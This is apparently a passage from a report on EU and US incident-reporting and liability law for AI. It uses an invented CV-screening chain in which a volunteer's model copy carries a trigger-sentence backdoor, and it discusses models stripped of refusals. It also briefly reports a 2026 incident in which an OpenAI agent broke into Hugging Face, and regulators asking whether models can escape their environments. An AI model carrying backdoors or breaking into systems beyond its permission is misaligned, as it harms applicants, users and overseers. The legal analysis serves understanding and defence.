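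Most providers report to the authority of the country where the incident occurred. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, some reports go to the AI Office instead, mainly when the same company or group developed both the model and the system. The software firm in the example reports to a national authority, but the developer would report to the AI Office if it sold its own CV tool.

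Lawyers could disagree about whether Article 73 already applies. It is in Chapter IX of the Act, while the postponed rules are in Chapter III, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* therefore lists the reporting duty as in force since 2 August 2026. But when legislators agreed on the delay, the law firm Pinsent Masons listed incident reporting among the high-risk duties. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are also postponed, so Article 73 probably won't apply to any CV tools until December 2027. A firm that discovers serious harm before then can still report it voluntarily.

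Providers of models with systemic risk must already report serious incidents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55(1)(c), which requires them to report "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets the deadlines in days. Under the Code, signatories should also provide an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025 and states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

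The developer in the example trained its model with 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is about one sixteenth of California's threshold and also below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If somebody tampers with a copy of the model, the developer normally has no duty to report it under any of these rules.

### A worked timeline

This timeline is set in early 2028, when Article 73 will clearly cover a newly released CV tool. The volunteer's copy has a backdoor that moves any CV containing a certain sentence to the top of the list.

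| Date in 2028 | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 10 January | The retailer starts using the tool | Retailer |
| Monday 31 January, morning | A recruiter sees the same odd sentence in the top CVs at four shops, and the retailer calls the software firm | Retailer |
| The same afternoon | The running file matches the hash the firm approved. Adding the sentence to test CVs sends them to the top, but not in a 4-bit copy that the firm makes from the developer's own weights. The firm switches off the tool for all customers | Software firm |
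| Tuesday 1 February | The firm stores the evidence and sends the hash and the test to its other customers, the hub, the volunteer and the developer | Software firm |
| Wednesday 2 February | The hub removes the copy, and the developer posts a warning | Hub, developer |
| Friday 4 February | The retailer finds the sentence in 36 of 2,400 applications, for 18 of its 80 vacancies. It had spread through a student forum, so many of the applicants who lost their places were older. The firm sends an initial report and says it will replace the model | Retailer, software firm |
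| Friday 11 February | The authority reaches its seven-day limit for taking appropriate measures. The firm puts its own tested copy into service | Authority, software firm |
| Tuesday 15 February | Last day for the report, counting from 31 January | Software firm |
| Friday 25 February | The retailer finishes reviewing all 540 applications for the 18 vacancies by hand | Retailer |
| Tuesday 29 February | The firm sends the complete report and finishes its internal review | Software firm |

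A ranking that rewards cheats is unfair to everyone else, but it does not necessarily breach rules that protect fundamental rights. The discovery about the student forum matters legally because it shows that older applicants probably lost out. That gives the firm good reason to suspect unlawful discrimination, so it should report at once instead of waiting for 15 February.

The two companies did well to contain the problem on the first day. If the retailer had waited a week before calling, the firm would have had eight days left to report by the cautious count, and the tool would have ranked about 800 more applications at the same rate. Testing the firm's own 4-bit copy was also important, because if that copy had reacted to the sentence too, the fault would probably have been in the developer's weights, and every copy made from them would have been suspect.

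The internal review should examine why the firm's original tests missed the backdoor. Ordinary test CVs would never have contained the trigger sentence, so more such tests would not have helped. The firm could have kept this backdoor out by compressing the developer's weights itself, which took less than a day once it had a reason to do so.

Removing the copy from the hub did not help anyone who had already downloaded it. Another firm that missed the warnings could keep using it to rank applicants for years.

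### What the Commission has been asking

The EU's handling of the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic gives some idea of what regulators want to know. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. According to the same report, he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

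In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information. The Commission's questions about security included whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot escape (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November it asked follow-up questions about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the companies' response.

On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Act exempts research, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission has had rules for such proceedings since 10 August. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing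 Act*, the rules cover how a provider must give access to its model, how the Commission selects independent experts, and how a company can respond to preliminary findings.

These cases concern developers' own agents, but the same questions could be asked about an incident anywhere in the supply chain. The software firm could use them to organise its record, listing each incident, the countries affected, the changes that followed, and anything its monitoring could not detect. It should keep the underlying logs for at least a year, because the Commission asked for details of the summer's incidents in October and November, and a system that deletes logs after 30 days would no longer have had them.

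A weakness of the Commission's approach is that a company cannot count incidents it failed to detect. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. They also want the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. Verification seems more urgent, since the Commission needs reliable facts before it can choose a penalty.

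### Complaining to the AI Office

If a model's provider does not help after an incident, a company that has built a system on the model can complain to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened on 31 July. It accepts complaints that a provider has breached Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act. These articles cover documentation, copyright and the summary of training data, as well as evaluation, cybersecurity and incident reports for models with systemic risk.

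The company fills in and signs a form, in any official EU language, and emails it to the office. It has to explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider, name a contact at the model's provider, describe the facts, and state which provisions it thinks the provider broke, preferably with supporting documents. The Commission treats complaints as confidential but does not accept anonymous ones. It assigns each complaint a reference number and tells the company if the complaint is ineligible. It gives no deadline for a decision, so a firm with a faulty model in service should contain the problem before filing a complaint.

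The channel would not have helped much in the worked example. The firm could not have used it against the hub, or against a volunteer who only compressed the model, because neither is the model's provider. The developer did not break the Act just because someone else tampered with a copy. The firm would have a case if the developer owed it documentation and refused to supply it, but a developer that releases a model below the systemic-risk threshold under a free and open-source licence may owe it none.

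The retailer cannot use this channel because it only deploys the tool. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts complaints from any person or company, but only about systems that the AI Office alone supervises. That excludes the CV tool, because the firm built it on another company's model. The retailer or a rejected applicant would have to complain to the national authority.

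## Who pays for harm done with an altered or misused model

A complaint to an authority can lead to a fine or an order to correct the tool, but fines go to the state. Anyone who wants compensation has to claim it from whoever is legally liable, and go to court if that party refuses to pay. A provider can breach the AI Act without harming anyone, and a company that has met all its duties under the Act may still have to pay for an injury.

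### What a court has to decide

Suppose the volunteer in the example deliberately removes the refusals from the developer's weights and publishes the stripped copy. A criminal uses it to write a program that destroys the files on thousands of home computers, and one family loses ten years of photographs. If the family sues the developer, the court will normally ask four questions:

1. **Was the model defective, or was the developer careless?** In a negligence claim, the family has to prove that the developer took less care than a reasonable company would have. Under strict product liability, it only has to prove that the product was defective, however careful the developer was.
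2. **Did the defect or carelessness cause the loss?** The usual test is whether the loss would have happened anyway. If the criminal could have downloaded an equally capable model elsewhere, the developer can argue that it would have. This turns the marginal-risk argument for releasing a model into a legal defence.
3. **Was the alteration or misuse foreseeable?** The developer need not have foreseen this particular crime, only harm of this general kind. It could hardly call the removal of refusals a surprise, since there are thousands of stripped models on public hubs.
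4. **Did somebody else's conduct break the chain of causation?** A deliberate crime often does. But a company can remain liable if the risk of that crime was the reason it should have taken precautions. A locksmith who fits a faulty lock cannot escape by blaming the burglar.

The locksmith comparison only partly fits the developer. A locksmith's customer pays for protection against burglars, but the developer of a general-purpose model has promised the family nothing. The hardest part of the family's case is therefore showing that the developer owed strangers some protection against criminals.

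### Which harms the new EU rules cover

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Software is now expressly a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over a network, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

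The directive does not mention model weights, and it does not count information or "mere source code" as products. But weights determine how a system behaves, so a court will probably treat them as software or as a component of the product that runs them.

Only people can claim, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage. If a defective AI product caused the harm, the results would be:

| Harm | Covered? |
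|---|---|
| A worker suffers burns after following an assistant's advice | Yes |
| A chatbot causes a psychological illness that a doctor certifies | Yes |
| A family loses its photographs | Yes, if restoring or losing them costs it money |
| The retailer loses its accounts | No, because it used the data professionally |
| A fake bank letter costs a pensioner her savings | No, because the loss is purely financial |
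| The CV tool rejects an applicant because of age | No, because discrimination alone does not count |

Most of the harm in the hiring example therefore falls outside the directive. The rejected applicant has to rely on discrimination law, usually against the retailer, and the pensioner has to seek compensation from the criminal or rely on national negligence law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents, stating that a company that sells one under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people but not for money the agent loses.

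Januschewsky (2026) argues in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the new product liability rules matter more than the AI Act for small software companies. This is plausible for a firm whose product could injure someone or wipe their files, but less convincing for the maker of a CV tool.

### Defects, later changes and free software

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers the product's design, its reasonably foreseeable use, any ability to learn after sale, and relevant cybersecurity requirements. A warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe, so a developer cannot avoid liability just by warning in the documentation that fine-tuning may weaken the model's refusals.

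Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a child playing with a machine. But in a recital, the European Parliament and Council describe foreseeable use as use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Writing malware is predictable but not lawful, so the recital, though not binding, suggests that a general-purpose model is not defective merely because a criminal can use it against strangers.

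Liability is different when the criminal attacks the product itself. If an intruder exploits a security flaw in a home assistant and deletes its owner's files, the manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by blaming the intruder. The same should apply if a firm builds the assistant on a copy of a model that has a hidden backdoor, and the backdoor makes the assistant less safe than the public can expect.

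**Faults that arise after sale.** A manufacturer normally escapes liability if it proves that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from something within its control, namely software, missing safety updates or a substantial modification. A host keeps control of its model because it can replace it at any time. An owner who fails to install an available update cannot hold the manufacturer liable for the lack of that update.

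It is harder to say whether the developer of an open-weight model keeps control of it. Control includes authorising somebody else to modify the product, and the MIT licence lets anyone modify the model. A claimant could therefore argue that the developer remains liable for every copy stripped of its safeguards. That seems too broad, because a general permission is not approval of a particular change, but the definition of control does not exclude it. Control also includes being able to supply updates, and courts will have to decide whether it is enough that an open-weight developer can publish updates but cannot install them.

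**Modifiers.** Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, becomes liable as its manufacturer. Where product safety law sets no test of its own, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
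- It creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk.

This test does not depend on computing power, so fine-tuning far too small to make a company the model's provider under the AI Act could still make it liable as a manufacturer. The company can avoid liability by proving that the damage came from a part it had not affected.

The first condition could have the odd result that removing a model's refusals is not a substantial modification, because a careful developer will have foreseen in its risk assessment that people might do this. A court could avoid this result by treating a change as foreseen only if the developer had planned for it, rather than just identified it as a risk.

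The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so the volunteer is probably exempt. A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid hosting may not be, because a free product can still be part of a business. If the software firm builds the volunteer's copy into a product, the firm, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in that copy.

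### Proof, and the limits of a contract

The injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. That would be very difficult for someone who cannot see inside a model, so the directive requires courts to presume a defect if the company withholds evidence it has to disclose, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctions. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

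When several companies are liable for the same damage, each can be required to pay all of it. The one that pays can then seek a contribution from the others. Contracts between the companies may determine how they share the cost, but no liability limit or indemnity reduces what the injured person can claim. An injured person can normally sue up to ten years after the product reached the market, so the software firm should keep its safety tests and model hashes for at least that long.

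### How far member states have got

A directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states had to have in force by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before that date, a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another 12 had drafts and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress.

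Germany has since joined the countries that finished. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced a parliamentary vote for 8 October, and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that the law passed that month and applies from 9 December. The Riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) reports that a committee supports a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027, so Sweden will be late. Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

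The delays matter because a directive does not by itself give people rights against private companies. In a country that has not yet passed the new law, a victim has to rely on the old one, which courts must interpret as closely to the directive as they can. The victim might also be able to sue the state for its delay, but that would be slow and uncertain.

National laws will also differ a little. The directive lets a manufacturer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Member states may remove this defence, and Reed Smith notes that Finland will continue to exclude it. A Finnish claimant could therefore win a claim over a backdoor that no known test would have found.

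### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, on claims that depend on fault. It would have helped claimants get evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. This could have helped the rejected applicant, whose loss the product rules exclude. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

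*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament in October 2026. Socialist and Green members wanted new liability rules, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act has no rules on who must compensate a victim.

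The summer's incidents involving AI agents have added to the pressure. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says several members of the parliament see gaps in the protection of people and businesses when AI companies' experiments cause harm. For instance, the product rules would not have helped Hugging Face after OpenAI's agent broke in, because Hugging Face is a company.

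### Negligence and product liability in the United States

American states have their own liability laws, built up mostly by courts. In a negligence case, the claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and caused the damage. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand gave a simple test for breach, under which a defendant is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution only makes the harm less likely, P is the reduction in probability.

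Suppose a release has a 2% chance of causing $50 million of harm. Filtering the training data costs $200,000 and reduces the chance to 1%. It therefore prevents an average of

1% × $50 million = $500,000

of harm, and leaving it out would be careless. If tamper-resistant training costs the same but attackers remove it so easily that the chance falls only to 1.9%, it prevents just $50,000, and a reasonable developer could do without it. Nobody knows these probabilities for a real model, but the test shows why evidence about how well safeguards work would matter in court.

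In the hiring chain, reasonable care would cover much of what each party is already assigned to do: testing and disclosure for the developer, new safety tests for the modifier, and supervision for the deployer.

Product liability usually depends on a defect in manufacture, design or warnings. For a design claim, many US states require proof that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. American law is less settled than EU law on whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let a mother's product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. American courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses in such cases.

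Older cases about machines are the closest comparison to a model stripped of its safeguards. In 1980 New York's highest court ruled in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* that the maker of a moulding machine was not liable for its design after a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate, even if the maker could have foreseen the change. In 1998, in *Liriano v. Hobart*, the same court held that a manufacturer might still be liable for failing to warn about the danger of using a meat grinder without its guard. In California, the maker has to prove that the alteration was too extraordinary to be reasonably foreseeable. A developer whose model was stripped would therefore have a much better defence in New York than in California.

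For the CV tool, discrimination law matters more. In July 2024 a federal court in California let a job applicant sue Workday, a maker of hiring software, on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent. An American applicant might therefore be able to sue the software firm as well as the retailer.

### New laws and cases

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, including those about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault, so a developer can argue that the person who removed its model's safeguards was responsible.

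The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. It would let victims sue developers for defective design or missing warnings, and would make deployers liable as developers if they substantially modified or deliberately misused a system. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

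Several American states sued OpenAI in 2026 over ChatGPT, and private claimants had already done so. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company in California for defective design, failure to warn and negligence. OpenAI denied liability, arguing among other things that Raine had misused ChatGPT. The state and private suits concern a hosted model that OpenAI controls, so they are unlikely to settle who is liable for harm done with a copy that someone else has altered.

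California nearly adopted an explicit rule on altered copies in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047, that September. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm from their models and from "derivatives", which included copies that others had fine-tuned. Responsibility would have passed to the modifier only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

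California's SB 1047 set its limit for modifiers at 30% of the bill's training threshold, which is close to the EU's one-third criterion but would have had nearly the opposite effect. In the EU, a modifier below the limit has no duties as a provider, and often nobody else is responsible for the lost safeguards. SB 1047 would have left the original developer responsible. The state's attorney general would have enforced this, and victims would not have gained a new right to sue.

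### Two versions of the invented chain

When the volunteer strips the safeguards on purpose, the family with the lost photographs will probably receive nothing. The criminal is liable but may be impossible to find or unable to pay. The directive exempts the volunteer, who acted as a hobbyist. The volunteer might still be liable under national negligence law, but the family would first have to find out who the volunteer is.

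The family could sue the developer if the model's open release counts as commercial. The developer would argue that the original model was not defective, that the volunteer created the danger later, and that it did not have to make the model safe for criminal use. Those arguments would probably succeed in most EU countries. In California, the developer could not claim that the removal of the safeguards was unforeseeable, but the family would still need to point to a safer design. Because tamper-resistant training fails easily, the family's best examples would be a model trained without the dangerous material or one that the developer hosted instead of releasing openly.

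A company that sold access to the copy with its safeguards removed would be much more exposed to liability. It would have customers, a bank account and control over the server, and a court could find it careless for ignoring obvious misuse.

Now suppose the software firm accidentally removes the safeguards when it fine-tunes its copy on old CVs. It later uses the same copy for an assistant that answers shop workers' questions. A worker asks whether mixing two cleaning products would clear a drain faster. The original model would have warned against mixing them, but the fine-tuned one recommends it. The worker inhales toxic gas and loses €40,000 in earnings.

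The EU rules work well in this case. The software firm supplied the assistant under its own name, the worker used it lawfully, and the advice was plainly unsafe. The firm cannot argue that the defect arose after it supplied the assistant, because it had already fine-tuned the model by then. It also cannot argue that nobody could have discovered the problem, because published experiments had shown that harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. It would owe the worker the full €40,000, even if its contract with the retailer limited its liability to €10,000.

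The developer would probably avoid liability by proving that its original model gave the right warning. The retailer may owe compensation as the worker's employer, even though it is not the manufacturer. In the United States, the worker could argue that the firm was negligent in not repeating its safety tests, and the result would depend less on whether software counts as a product.

### Should developers pay for foreseeable tampering?

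The best argument for making developers pay is that they know the most about the model and can still decide not to publish it. This is also the best argument for making them assess versions without safeguards before release. The person who removes the safeguards is often anonymous, so if the developer does not pay, the victim usually bears the loss. The developer then has less reason to consider that loss when choosing how to release the model.

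One argument against holding developers liable is that a company earns nothing directly from a free download, so it cannot add the cost of liability to the price. It also cannot limit how many people copy the model or what they do with it. If claims were unlimited, many developers would stop publishing weights, and honest users would lose models they can inspect and run privately. Large companies could afford the risk more easily than universities or startups, so liability might also concentrate the market.

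Liability can be shared, so holding the developer responsible doesn't excuse the criminal who chose to destroy the family's files or the volunteer who chose to remove the refusals. A court can hold the criminal mainly to blame and still find that the developer was careless to publish a dangerous model without testing it. Making the developer pay for other people's choices may still seem as unfair as charging a toolmaker for a burglary. That comparison becomes weaker as the possible harm grows, because a model might do far more damage than a burglar's tools, for example by helping someone start an epidemic.

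For deliberate tampering, a negligence rule is better than strict liability for every altered copy, which would make developers pay for ordinary fraud that criminals could have committed with dozens of other models. A developer should be liable if it published weights without competent worst-case tests, or despite bad results, and a model stripped of its safeguards then contributed to the serious harm that such tests look for. A developer that tested properly and found its model well below a danger threshold should not be liable, even though this would leave some victims without compensation, including the family in the example.

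### What insurance can and cannot do

Insurance helps ensure that a liable company can pay. The software firm might not have €40,000 to spare, and a serious injury could cost far more. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their product, cyber and professional policies cover the newly covered harms, including lost data and psychological injury, and to look at the countries covered, any indemnities they have given, and exclusions. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wordings to exclude claims involving generative AI from general liability policies.

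An insurer can also make firms more careful. It might charge less if a firm records the hash of every model it uses, repeats safety tests after fine-tuning and can switch the tool off at any hour. These conditions could influence small firms that regulators rarely inspect. But an insurer needs past claims to set a fair price, and few so far have involved altered models.

Harm is also harder to insure when many firms use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 software firms, each with a 1% chance per year of a €500,000 claim. It expects ten claims a year, costing €5 million. If the firms' risks are independent, it will very rarely see more than 20 claims in a year. But if all the firms use the same model and one hidden fault affects every copy, there could be a 1% chance each year that all 1,000 claim at once, for €500 million. The average yearly cost is still €5 million, but the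 insurer might go bankrupt. Insurers therefore have reason to ask which model each customer uses, and to limit their total cover for customers using the same one.

Ordinary liability insurance would not compensate the family whose files a criminal destroyed, because it pays only when an insured person is liable and normally excludes deliberate harm. The family's own insurance might cover the loss. The directive also allows member states to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for victims of defective products when no one is liable or the liable party cannot pay. A levy on companies that sell AI products could finance such a scheme. But the scheme would help this family only if the country extended it to people harmed by models that were not legally defective when released.
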